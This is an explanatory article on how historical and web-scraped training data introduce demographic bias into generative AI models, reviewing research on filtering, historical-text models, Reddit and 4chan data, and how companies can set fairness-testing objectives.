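# Demographic bias in generative AI: how historical and web-scraped data cause it, and which fairness problems a company should test first

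## What does it mean for a generative model to be biased?

A generative model is an AI system that learns patterns from examples and uses them to produce new text, images, audio or video. Most of the examples come from the web, and some are old. They reflect people's habits in writing about and picturing women and men, racial groups, religions, ages and classes, and the model learns those habits along with grammar and visual perspective. The resulting systematic skew in its output, for or against a group of people, is usually called demographic bias.

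A generative model can be biased even if none of its outputs is insulting, because it may include some groups too rarely. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six leading language models the first words of a story in which a talking animal sets off somewhere, and let each model finish it. Of the 3,400 stories about bears, eight (about 0.2%) had a female bear. When people completed almost the same line in an earlier survey, 11.2% of their bears were female.

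A model can also be biased in how it portrays people, even when it represents groups in equal numbers. Asked for pictures of doctors, an image model might draw as many women as men, yet show the men examining patients and the women smiling at the camera. Image search engines had a similar problem before generative models did. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) describe research in which search results showed women as "smiling" or "beautiful" and men as "leaders" or "engineers".

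### How developers build a model, and where bias gets in

Text models and image models go through much the same stages. The first is scraping, in which programs copy web pages, forum threads and digitised books, or images and the text beside them. The data collected depends on who writes, who posts and who gets photographed. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language, the varieties of English that many Black Americans speak, is often scarce and misrepresented in the open text collections used for training.

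Filtering comes next, and it can discard most of the material. *Mage-Flow* (2026), a technical report on an image model, describes cutting roughly 10 billion image-text pairs to about 1.3 billion. *Lens* (2026) describes another image model's filters, which remove corrupted files, small images, sexual content, watermarks, blur, bad exposure, near-duplicates and any picture that scores too low on an automatic measure of beauty. Most of these filters are routine, but the beauty score turns somebody's taste into a number and applies it to hundreds of millions of pictures. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of one such scorer, notes that earlier researchers had found gender and cultural bias in other common filters.

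Text filters can be biased too. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four training-data filters and three guardrails, which block a finished product's output, on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Both kinds of filter flagged sentences about transgender people, women and Central Americans too often, and both frequently let explicit hate speech through. Human annotators who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the training filters flagged. A filter meant to protect a group can therefore reduce the amount of ordinary text about it.

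Image models also need captions, which are often written by another model. In *LLaDA-Image* (2026), two vision-language models caption each picture from its content alone. If a captioning model labeled a woman in scrubs "nurse" and a man in the same clothes "doctor", the image model would learn to link each job to a gender, even if the photographs were balanced.

Pre-training comes next and is the largest stage. The model learns to predict text or reconstruct images across the whole filtered collection. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 saved copies of text models from different points in training. They tested which sentence in a pair each copy assigned a higher probability, one stereotyped ("Italy is known for being full of lazy people") and one not (the same sentence with "diligent"). In one small open model, the preference for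 stereotypes rose fastest during roughly the first 7% of pre-training and changed little afterward.

Post-training turns this raw predictor into a model that answers requests. For a text model, this usually means fine-tuning on example answers, then training on comparisons of answers made by people or programs, and sometimes reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes a similar process for image models, with fine-tuning on curated pictures followed by optimisation on preferences. Whoever picks the examples and rates the outputs influences how the model depicts people.

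Studies seem at first to disagree about how much post-training changes bias. Yahia and colleagues found that overall bias stayed nearly flat through post-training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested a later model from the same open family, using prompts that asked for writing about workers in 15 occupations without stating their gender. Compared with the pre-trained model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The two studies measured different things, however. Yahia and colleagues scored which of two sentences a model rates as more probable, while Gadhia and colleagues counted the gender of characters in its stories. Gadhia and colleagues also report that the pre-trained model's occupational stereotypes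 persisted despite the higher female count. Post-training probably changes who appears in a model's writing more easily than it changes what the model associates with them, though two small model families are thin support for a general rule.

Last, the company that sells the product usually adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request) and often a guardrail. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2024) compared models with and without a safety system prompt and found that the prompt reduced stereotyped output but did not eliminate it.

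Much of the stage-by-stage evidence comes from fully open models, because their developers publish the data and intermediate copies of the model. The developers of the best-known commercial models publish nothing comparable. Melanie Walsh, one of the researchers behind the bear stories, told the University of Washington (2026) that her team "can only poke at them from the outside". Similarly, a company that builds on a commercial model can see that its output is skewed, but will often have to guess which stage introduced the skew.

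### Bias, fairness and harm

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) starts from the statistician's meaning of bias. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, its publication on the subject, describe an effect that makes a result unrepresentative by distorting it systematically. Random error differs in that it evens out over many tries. They consider this meaning too narrow for AI and divide bias by source:

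- **Systemic bias** comes from the way institutions work, and needs no prejudice on anyone's part. If medical schools once admitted few women, a photo archive of doctors shows mostly men.
- **Human bias** comes from the shortcuts in people's thinking. A rater who finds a man more convincing as a doctor gives his picture the higher mark.
- **Statistical and computational bias** comes from samples that do not match the population, and from the way algorithms process them. A collection heavy with stock photographs from one country will do it.

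The doctor examples are illustrations and don't come from NIST. All three sources can bias a single image, which is one reason that rebalancing the training data rarely solves the problem. Schwartz and colleagues say that zero risk of bias is not achievable and that bias is not always bad.

Whether a bias is unfair is a matter of judgement. Few readers would call it unfair that a story set in a medieval monastery is full of men. *Product Fairness Testing for Developers*, a Google training guide by Rashid, Chaganty and colleagues, defines algorithmic unfairness as unjust or prejudicial treatment connected with characteristics such as race, income, sexual orientation or gender. This definition depends largely on the word "unjust", and people disagree about what it covers. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) observes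 that researchers hold conflicting definitions of fairness but broadly agree that it depends on context. This makes fairness hard to judge for the developer of a general-purpose model, who doesn't know the context in which it will be used, but the company that puts the model into a product knows more about that context.

Unfair output can do two kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds an opportunity, such as a job, loan or service. Hiring is the standard example, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested one open model on hiring decisions. It found that the model's age bias worsened during fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards. Representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group or from leaving the group out. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) explains that output can change people's beliefs about a group, and so the group's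 standing in society. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which output causes representational harm only if it helps entrench a harmful social hierarchy. Under that definition, harm depends on the output's effects in society, so a test that looks only at output can find a risk of harm but not the harm itself.

Allocative harm has some numerical conventions. US enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact when it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. There is no such rule for pictures and stories. The two harms also overlap. Raman and colleagues give the example of speech recognition, which makes more errors with speakers of African American English. If a court uses that software, the errors enter the official record, where they can affect a judgment.

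### Missing people and badly drawn people

Under-representation means that a group appears in a model's output at a rate below a stated baseline. Inappropriate portrayal means that the group appears in a stereotyped, demeaning, sexualised or otherwise distorted way. You can't infer much about one problem from the other.

Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, had three language models write biographies and character sketches for 63 occupations without specifying gender. Women outnumbered men on average, even in many occupations where men hold most of the real jobs. The descriptions still differed by gender, and the words tied to women included "compassionate" and "empathetic". Women therefore appeared often, but in a stereotyped way. An image model could do the reverse, drawing only one woman among fifty surgeons but showing her operating exactly as the men do.

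Bad portrayal can also be hard to detect when a model rarely produces people from a group. In the same experiment, two of the three models produced no non-binary people, and the third produced so few that the researchers could not analyse how it described them. But appearing more often can harm a group too, for example when it dominates a model's pictures of criminals. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) counts both over-exposure and under-exposure as representational harms.

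Under-representation is visible only across many outputs. One picture of a male doctor is not evidence of it, since any single picture has to show somebody. A single picture can, however, be demeaning on its own. Some stereotypes are noticeable only when a pattern repeats, such as when the women in a hundred pictures all smile while the men work.

### Why "under" needs a baseline

Suppose an image model is asked for 100 pictures of someone in a certain occupation, and 20 show women. Whether that is too few depends on the standard.

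| Baseline | Women expected in 100 images | What 20 women amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Today's workforce, 40% women | 40 | Half the expected number |
| Equal shares | 50 | Two-fifths of the expected number |
| A scene set in 1900, if women then held 5% of these jobs | 5 | Four times the expected number |

The workforce and historical shares in the example are invented, but researchers do choose between different standards. Mickel and colleagues compare their results with both US labour statistics and an even split, while Finkley and colleagues use stories written by people. When a user asks for a scene from 1900, the standard follows from the request, and a correction that pushes every picture towards equal shares can make the scene historically inaccurate.

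Engelmann and Susser argue that workforce figures are not a neutral standard. They cite Safiya Noble's earlier study of image search, in which "doctors" returned mostly men and "nurses" mostly women. The results were roughly accurate for the United States at the time, but arguably still reinforced the idea that medicine's senior jobs belong to men. A model that matches the present exactly will reproduce any injustice that shaped the present. Engelmann and Susser grant that there are reasonable arguments on the other side, and that departing from the facts may reduce reliability and trust. For example, a picture in which half the doctors are women would not help a teacher show a class how few women once practised medicine. Showing every group in equal shares also makes little sense for small groups, such as non-binary people, for whom Mickel and colleagues use a population share of about 1.6%.

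A human baseline is also skewed. People in the animal-story survey wrote 39.8% male characters and 13.4% female ones, so a model that matched those proportions exactly would still produce about three male characters for every female one.

Then there is the question of what to divide by. The open model OLMo 3 gave only 3.2% of its animals a female pronoun, about a quarter of the human rate. But it left 85.3% of them without a gender. Among the animals that did get one, roughly 22% were female, against 25% in the human stories. By the first count OLMo 3 nearly erases female characters, and by the second it is close to human writers. GPT-5.1 does badly either way, at 1.8% of all its animals and under 3% of the gendered ones. A finding of under-representation therefore has to state its denominator along with its baseline. (The survey used only a river setting and drew on one publication's readers,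 so small gaps between people and models should not carry much weight.)

### Unfair output as a testing objective

Fairness testing works better when a tester describes one unfair output and looks for it. A tester can't determine whether a model is fair overall, because definitions of fairness conflict and some bias will always remain. A *fairness degradation objective* is a testing goal that targets one such output. The phrase is a working description, not a standard term, but the idea is already in use. Rashid and colleagues describe product fairness testing as carefully choosing inputs that may produce undesirable outputs. One of their examples is a model that generates a question describing older people negatively in terms of their competence, appearance or bodies.

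Fairness testing is a branch of red teaming, in which people or programs look for inputs that make a system fail. Fairness testers seldom need trick prompts. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) found omission, subordination and stereotyping in language models' answers to everyday prompts. Searching for offensive words will also miss most of this bias. Rashid and colleagues give an example from a text game that, they note, contains no obvious bad words to filter.

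An objective for testing under-representation might be to "find ordinary requests for pictures of doctors for which fewer than 30 of 100 results show a woman, where the user has asked for no particular period or place". This specifies the group, the request, the count and the baseline, but someone has to justify the number 30. An objective for testing portrayal needs a description instead of a threshold, such as "find a story in which an older employee is confused by technology although the request never mentioned it". One such story is enough to meet the objective, but how often users see them must be measured separately. A tester who finds none has learned only that the requests they tried did not produce one.

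## How do historical records carry old prejudice into a model?

Historical records can bias a model in three ways. Some documents, such as a newspaper column that calls immigrants dishonest, state the prejudices of their time. Others accurately describe an unequal society. For example, a directory of physicians from 1900 can be correct in every entry and still list hardly any women. Other records contain decisions about people, such as whom a company hired, and a developer may use them to teach a model what a good decision looks like.

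Each kind of record needs a different remedy. A filter that searches for hateful language can remove some of the newspaper columns, but it will keep the directory, which contains nothing hateful. Fact-checking won't help with the directory either, because its facts are right. A model trained on thousands of such entries will still learn that doctors are usually men. Before training a model on past decisions, the developer has to ask whether they were fair.

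Amazon ran into this last problem with a hiring tool. Jeffrey Dastin reported the story for Reuters in October 2018, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing unnamed people who knew the project. From 2014, an Amazon team built programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. They learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected for those terms but could not be sure the programs would not disfavour women in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at the ratings but never relied on them alone.

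Amazon's tool ranked applicants rather than generating text, but a company could repeat the mistake by fine-tuning a generative model on old performance reviews and asking it to draft new ones. If managers used to rate women lower for the same work, the model will learn to do so as part of the task, even if none of the reviews contains an insult.

### Seventy years of bestselling novels

If old text carries old prejudice, models trained on text from different decades should differ. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, tested this with 593 popular novels from 1950 to 2019, mostly taken from bestseller lists. They sorted the novels by decade and fine-tuned three existing language models on each decade separately. Each resulting model then completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing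 for is", 50 times per sentence, and GPT-4 sorted the completions by the kind of person they described. These are the results for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta:

| Completion | Model tuned on 1950s novels | Model tuned on 2010s novels |
|---|---|---|
| CEO is a man | 60% | 42% |
| CEO is a woman | 8% | 22% |
| Mathematician is Black | 28% | 6% |
| Mathematician is White | 20% | 10% |
| Mathematician is Asian | 2% | 8% |
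| Islam is linked with defacing a monument | 22% | 48% |

As one might expect, the share of women among CEO completions that gave a gender rose from 4 of 34 to 11 of 33. Many completions gave no gender.

The other findings show the opposite. The later model mentioned both white and Black mathematicians less often, so part of the fall in Black mathematicians may only mean that it mentioned race less often. But even among completions that named one of the three racial groups, Black mathematicians fell from 14 of 25 to 3 of 12. Among completions about the monument that named a religion, those that pointed to Islam rose from 11 of 26 to 24 of 25.

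Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the rise for Islam reflects attitudes after the attacks of September 11, 2001, since the figure went from 26% in the 1990s model to 38% in the 2000s model. This is plausible, but the figure had already gone from 34% in the 1960s model to 18% in the 1970s and 36% in the 1980s. Each prompt had 50 completions, so a 12-point change is a difference of six completions. The overall rise is therefore more credible than an explanation of the change in any one decade.

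It is also unclear how much of each figure comes from the novels, because fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a great deal of modern text. Bestsellers of the 1950s seem unlikely to have featured many Black mathematicians. Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the books matter most, because three different models showed similar patterns after fine-tuning. Averaged over the decades, all three described nurses as women in 69% to 73% of completions. But the nurse results would also be similar if all three models had learned the same stereotype from the web. The results for CEOs varied more, with women in 10% of Llama's completions and 26% of those from Google's Gemini.

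Despite these doubts, the study is a good reason not to assume that newer text is less biased. Attitudes towards different groups change separately, and a war or terrorist attack can produce a lot of hostile writing about one group while attitudes towards another improve. Prejudice can also become less open without going away. In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, researcher Dan Jurafsky says that current methods of aligning models with human preferences hide the problem and leave covert racism untouched. His colleague Kalluri adds that as models get larger, overt racism falls but covert racism rises. A company that dropped everything written before 2000 from its training data would remove many old slurs but keep any prejudice that later writers expressed politely.

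### Models trained only on old text

A cleaner test is to train a model from scratch only on old documents. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest such model they know of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Its makers also trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation.

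Talkie's training was nearly free of modern influence, but some later material slipped through the date filter, so the model has a little information about the Second World War and the United Nations. To turn it into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs drawn from old reference books, including etiquette and letter-writing manuals. They then used one of Anthropic's Claude models to rate its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. These steps could have made talkie's answers more or less prejudiced. Claude may have reduced the prejudice by giving milder answers higher ratings, while the etiquette manuals may have added to it by prescribing different manners for men and women.

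The makers of talkie report almost nothing about prejudice. In a two-sentence note in their announcement, they explain that the model reflects the culture and values of its training texts and can produce output that offends users. The note includes no examples or measurements.

In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), who are critics of talkie, asked the model whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. Its answer was that it would not, and that Black and white people "should be kept separate". They also quote an answer that calls women intellectually inferior to men. The three are doctoral students, two in history and one in computer science, and one had raised the gaps in the archive with the talkie team before the model's release. Their examples prove that talkie can produce such answers, but not how often it does.

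A psychology experiment offers slightly firmer evidence. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie complete 12 sentences on moral questions. They sampled each sentence repeatedly, discarded unclear completions and gave priority to the position that appeared most often. For marriage between people of different races, the chosen completion was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Disapproval was therefore probably the usual result for that sentence, not a chance one. However, this is one sentence about race, and the experiment was not designed to measure prejudice.

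The experiment does show that such answers affect the people who read them. The 240 participants talked either to talkie or to GPT-5.5 and tried to predict its moral judgements. Before and after the conversation, they rated how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. Yakura and colleagues warn against treating talkie as a person from 1930, because literate and well-connected people produced most of the writing that survives. A museum or school that offers a chatbot "from 1930" could teach people that everyone then thought as the published writers did.

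In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models, of 47, 107 and 349 million parameters, on about 3.1 billion words of Polish printed between 1800 and 1918. When prompted with a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model produced the antisemitic stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest imitated the tone of a population study and made up its numbers, comparing 700,000 foreign Jews with 82,000 in the whole province. Readers may find the second answer harder to recognise as prejudice because it looks like research.

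That prompt invited the topic, so Kocur also ran neutral prompts that named no group. Of 2,577 continuations from the largest model, 320 (12.4%) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of those, in random order, and judged three prejudiced. If the same share of all 320 were prejudiced, they would make up a little over 1% of all the continuations, but the upper end of the 95% interval for that share is seven times the lower end. Five AI models also judged 301 continuations from an earlier version of the screen, but this didn't narrow the estimate, because the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest. The screen also didn't cover remarks about women, although Kocur notes that print of the period contained plenty of misogyny.

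Talkie's twin should make a better test possible. The two models share a design and a computing budget, so a difference in prejudice between them would come mostly from the data. Researchers have compared them in two studies, but neither measured prejudice. Levine and colleagues found that talkie did worse on tests of general knowledge, and that removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models fit real passages from 1831 to 1930. When filling a gap in a passage, talkie gave the highest probability to the authentic answer 39.5% of the time, against 18.2% for the twin. Yakura and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as their comparison, and list a matched modern model as future work.

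It is well established that models trained only on old text can produce racist, sexist and antisemitic statements. Researchers do not yet know how often these models do so, or how much more often than a similar model trained on the web.

### Why old archives are hard to clean

Developers who want to avoid copyright disputes have a strong reason to use old text, because most out-of-copyright text is old. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes work on cleaning Common Corpus, a very large public-domain collection whose texts come mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

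They found that filters made for web pages worked badly on historical text. The filter they tested tended to give higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, and it reacted to harmless uses of words such as "fear" and "army". Lists of banned words also fail, partly because they flag harmless text. In one set of historical newspapers, the word "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal. Such lists also miss formally phrased prejudice, like talkie's sentence about interracial marriage.

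Scanning adds to the difficulty, because software has to recognise the letters in photographs of old books and newspapers. Kocur tried to correct 20 scanned passages by hand. In the 11 that could be read as running text, only 0.68% of characters were wrong. The other nine were beyond repair, mostly because the software had mixed up neighbouring columns or articles. In text like that, a filter may be unable to identify whether an insult comes from an editorial or from a letter attacking it. Newer recognition software is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserted modern facts into old pages.

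A company filtering web text can use a crude filter because it has far more text than it needs. Public-domain text is scarcer, so Arnett and colleagues wanted a method that would discard little of it. They first scored a few passages by hand and used them to refine instructions for Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model. Llama then scored two million passages in nine languages from 0 to 3 in each of five categories: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A 0 means the passage promotes no bias, a 1 that it implies some, a 2 that it states a bias clearly but not aggressively, and a 3 that it openly promotes hatred or the superiority of one group.

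Llama is too slow to score a whole archive, so the team trained a small classifier, Celadon, to imitate it, using about 640,000 of the scored passages. Celadon processes 100,000 passages in five minutes, against nearly three and a half hours for Llama. The five scores together decide what happens to a passage:

| Celadon's scores | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Total of 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Keep the passage unchanged |
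| Total of 4 to 6, or a single 3 and nothing else | Keep it and add a content warning written by Llama |
| Total of 7 or more | Have Llama rewrite it |

Arnett and colleagues call this a balanced approach, since removing too much would destroy the historical character of the collection, but it is lenient towards some kinds of prejudice. An essay calmly arguing that women are less intelligent than men would probably score 2 for gender and 0 for everything else, and would stay in the training data unchanged. An essay devoted entirely to racial hatred would score 3 and get a warning. To reach 7, a passage has to score in at least three categories. A bloody war report with some racial and religious contempt could do so more easily than either essay, especially since Llama gave high scores to any description of violence. The thresholds are adjustable, and a developer worried about one group should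 probably set a limit for each category as well as for the total.

Celadon scored disability correctly in more than 98% of test passages, but nearly 98% of its training passages scored 0 in that category, so a program that always answered 0 would do about as well. On a weighted measure that allows for this, Celadon scores between 70% and 75% across the five categories. That measure reflects agreement with Llama's scores, not human judgement, and the team had only 15 passages annotated by people. Arnett and colleagues also don't report whether a model trained on the treated text produces less prejudice, which is what a developer would most want to know.

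### The case for leaving the text alone

Historians use the prejudice in old newspapers as evidence. A scholar studying how antisemitic language spread through the Polish press needs a model that has learned that language, and Kocur argues that suppressing it would make the models less useful for historical research. Rewriting seems worse than deletion for this purpose. When Arnett and colleagues asked Llama to remove toxic content but keep the original style, it rewrote passages that contained only a toxic belief to oppose that belief. A model trained on those passages would learn to attribute opinions Llama wrote in 2024 to people in 1880.

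Prompting a modern model to imitate the past may not be an adequate substitute for training on period text. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked experts whether answers from several models could have come from a writer in 1914. The experts accepted 64% of the answers from GPT-4o and 80% of those from a smaller model fine-tuned on passages from the period. The experts found the task hard, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric an answer should be to sound right for 1914. The researchers tentatively concluded that simulating the past reliably may require pre-training on period text. Their concern that present-day norms will affect a model of the past also applies to text filtered for toxicity, though they weren't writing about such filters.

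Newer results weaken this argument for chatbots. In *Chronologic*, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 out of 100 for writing passages to fit a given historical setting, while the chat version of talkie scored 32.9. But the modern models exaggerated. Their female characters, for example, could be much more pious than those in real novels of the time. A company that wants a Victorian character for a game may do better with a current model than with an old archive, but it would still have to test for this exaggeration.

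Some historians also object to leaving the text as it is. Polay and colleagues argue that talkie's archive was never a fair record of the past. Much of what people wrote was never printed, much of what was printed has not been digitised, and white, male and elite writers probably dominate what remains. They report that the talkie team described guardrails as putting a thumb on the scale, and reply that the choice of documents had already tipped it. The Polish collection is similarly limited, since almost four-fifths of it comes from a single digital library. Leaving such an archive unfiltered preserves its prejudices accurately, but the views of the people they were aimed at are still missing.

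The two sides agree more about what the public should see. Kocur released the Polish models to researchers with a content statement and terms of use, and recommends against any public chatbot without a filter and a visible explanation of what it is. Talkie's public version got a filter only after release. The filter covers flagged answers with a notice that they may be inappropriate and a button to show them anyway. Polay and colleagues would prefer a warning that the answer is probably incomplete and at best a narrow view of the past.

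## What do scraped web pages and comment boards add?

Most of a large model's training text is much newer than talkie's and comes from the web. Some of it comes from forums, where people argue and insult one another, often anonymously. The people who post and vote on a forum determine whose views and interests are common in the data, even when everyone is polite. Their posts may also include slurs and stereotypes. Filtering can remove some of the slurs, but it cannot add the views of people who never posted.

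### How forum text gets into the training data

A developer can add a forum's posts directly to training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. General web crawls such as Common Crawl, a free archive of public pages, also collect forum threads, along with news, shop listings and advertisements.

Since 2024, developers have also paid for forum text. Reddit is a site where users post links and comments in topic-based communities and vote on each other's posts. In February 2024, it announced a licensing deal with Google worth $60 million a year, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). Google said the deal would help it "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit's content, according to Engadget's *Reddit is licensing its content to Google*. OpenAI reached an agreement with Reddit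 that May, which also covers training, according to Fortune (2024).

Forum votes can shape training data even if the developer uses none of the comments. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* describes how OpenAI built the data for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. OpenAI collected the links from all Reddit submissions up to December 2017 with a score of at least 3, which it said suggested that other users had found the link interesting, whether "educational or funny". It removed duplicates and pages that were not in English, and left out Wikipedia because it already had a copy. The result was about 8 million documents, which Reddit's users had in effect selected without knowing it. GPT-3's training data later included an expanded version of the collection.

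Much less is public about current models. Google and OpenAI have licences to train on Reddit posts, but the licences don't show how many posts went into a given model, which communities they came from or how they were filtered. A company that builds on a commercial model should assume that the model has learned from forums, but it cannot look up which ones.

Reddit is also making its data harder to access. It plans to close its older public data feed in March 2027 while keeping its existing agreements (MediaPost, *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements*, 2026). *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the site will test showing pages only to logged-in users, partly to stop AI companies from scraping them. Reddit is also suing Anthropic over alleged scraping (Rijo, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, 2026).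 In July 2026, *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (Qué!, 2026) reported that Reddit was debating whether to renew its deal with Google. But new restrictions don't erase the copies that developers already hold, so old posts may stay in use for years.

### Whose interests the votes favour

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) objected in *RealToxicityPrompts* to using Reddit votes as a sign of quality, because this favours the language and views of Reddit's users, who skewed male in a 2016 survey. Reddit has since grown to about 130 million daily users (*Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals*, The Straits Times, 2026), and the skew may be different today. The 2016 survey is still relevant to GPT-2, because the links used for its training data dated from 2017 or earlier.

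If two equally good health pages, one about the prostate and one about menopause, are posted to a community where three-quarters of the voters are men, the prostate page is more likely to collect three votes. The model then has less text about menopause to learn from, and an abuse filter would not catch the problem because nobody has written anything hostile.

Some groups' writing is scarce in web data no matter how a developer picks the pages. According to earlier work cited in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), only 0.07% of the documents in C4, a cleaned collection of Common Crawl pages, are in African American English.

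### How much abuse the pages contained

Gehman and colleagues also measured how much of GPT-2's training data was toxic. They used Perspective API, an automatic detector that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. They counted a document as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more out of 1.

By that measure, 4.3% of GPT-2's documents were toxic, or roughly 340,000 of the 8 million, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive communities. Gehman and colleagues found half that share, 2.1%, in an open imitation of the collection, but the two cover different periods, so this does not mean the exclusions made things worse. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's documents had been linked in The_Donald, a community that Reddit had quarantined (restricted access to), and at least 4,000 in WhiteRights, which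 Reddit had banned. Blocking a community doesn't necessarily block the pages its members share, because someone else can post the same link elsewhere.

Toxicity scores also measure prejudice poorly. An article from The_Donald that insults Melania Trump's intelligence and accent scored 0.84, while one from WhiteRights about the "anti White media" scored 0.61.

To test whether such pages affect a model, the team trained GPT-2 further on either non-toxic or toxic web documents. Each version then generated text without a prompt. The chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 tries was 33% for the original GPT-2, 9% after training on the non-toxic documents and 93% after training on the toxic ones. This is good evidence that the data causes the toxic output, because the versions started from the same model.

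Extra training on non-toxic text reduced the problem but did not solve it. Given harmless openings from real web sentences, the model with this training still had a 23% chance of producing something toxic at least once in 25 tries, compared with 48% for the original. These models had none of the post-training that current chatbots get, so the rates are out of date.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li and colleagues suspected that removing all abusive text from the training data might not be the best policy for a developer who intends to correct the model afterwards. To test this, they trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with one billion parameters, from scratch. Every version got the same amount of C4, which served as the clean text. They then added 4chan posts to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained each mixture twice, with different random seeds,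 to reduce the influence of chance.

The models all trained on the same amount of clean text, so a shortage of it can't explain any difference between them. But the models with more 4chan data also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion.

The models then continued 3,000 openings from Gehman and colleagues' collection of web sentences and 3,000 from ToxiGen, whose toxic passages target 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people. Perspective scored the continuations from 0 (least toxic) to 100 (most toxic).

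Li and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the toxicity. The simplest was an instruction to be respectful. They also fine-tuned the models on example answers or trained them on preferences. In steering, they looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic text from other text, and pushed the activity away from it while the model wrote. These are the average scores for the clean model and the one with 10% 4chan:

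| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean model | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Web sentences, clean model | Web sentences, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

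Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. After any of these treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment, though the difference was small for fine-tuning. With steering, the benefit was greatest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. At higher shares, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues tested a share of 25% to make sure they found the turning point, but they advise against using that much.

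The strong-steering row makes the 4chan data look more useful than it is, because steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, which the researchers measured as higher loss. Strong steering raised the loss from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean model, but from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 4chan model. It is fairer to compare the clean model under strong steering with the 4chan model under medium steering, where the loss was 2.85. The 4chan model is then still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on the web sentences (14.3 against 13.3). The evidence for including the forum text is stronger with preference training, which more than halved toxicity on the web sentences relative to the clean model, with nearly equal losses (2.73 and 2.71).

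### Why abusive text might help

The proposed explanation is that training on 4chan data gave the models a more distinct concept of toxicity. A language model seems to represent many concepts as directions in a space of internal numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. If toxic text is rare in training, the toxicity direction may overlap heavily with the directions for unrelated concepts, so that pushing the model away from toxicity disturbs those concepts too. More toxic examples should make the toxicity direction easier to isolate.

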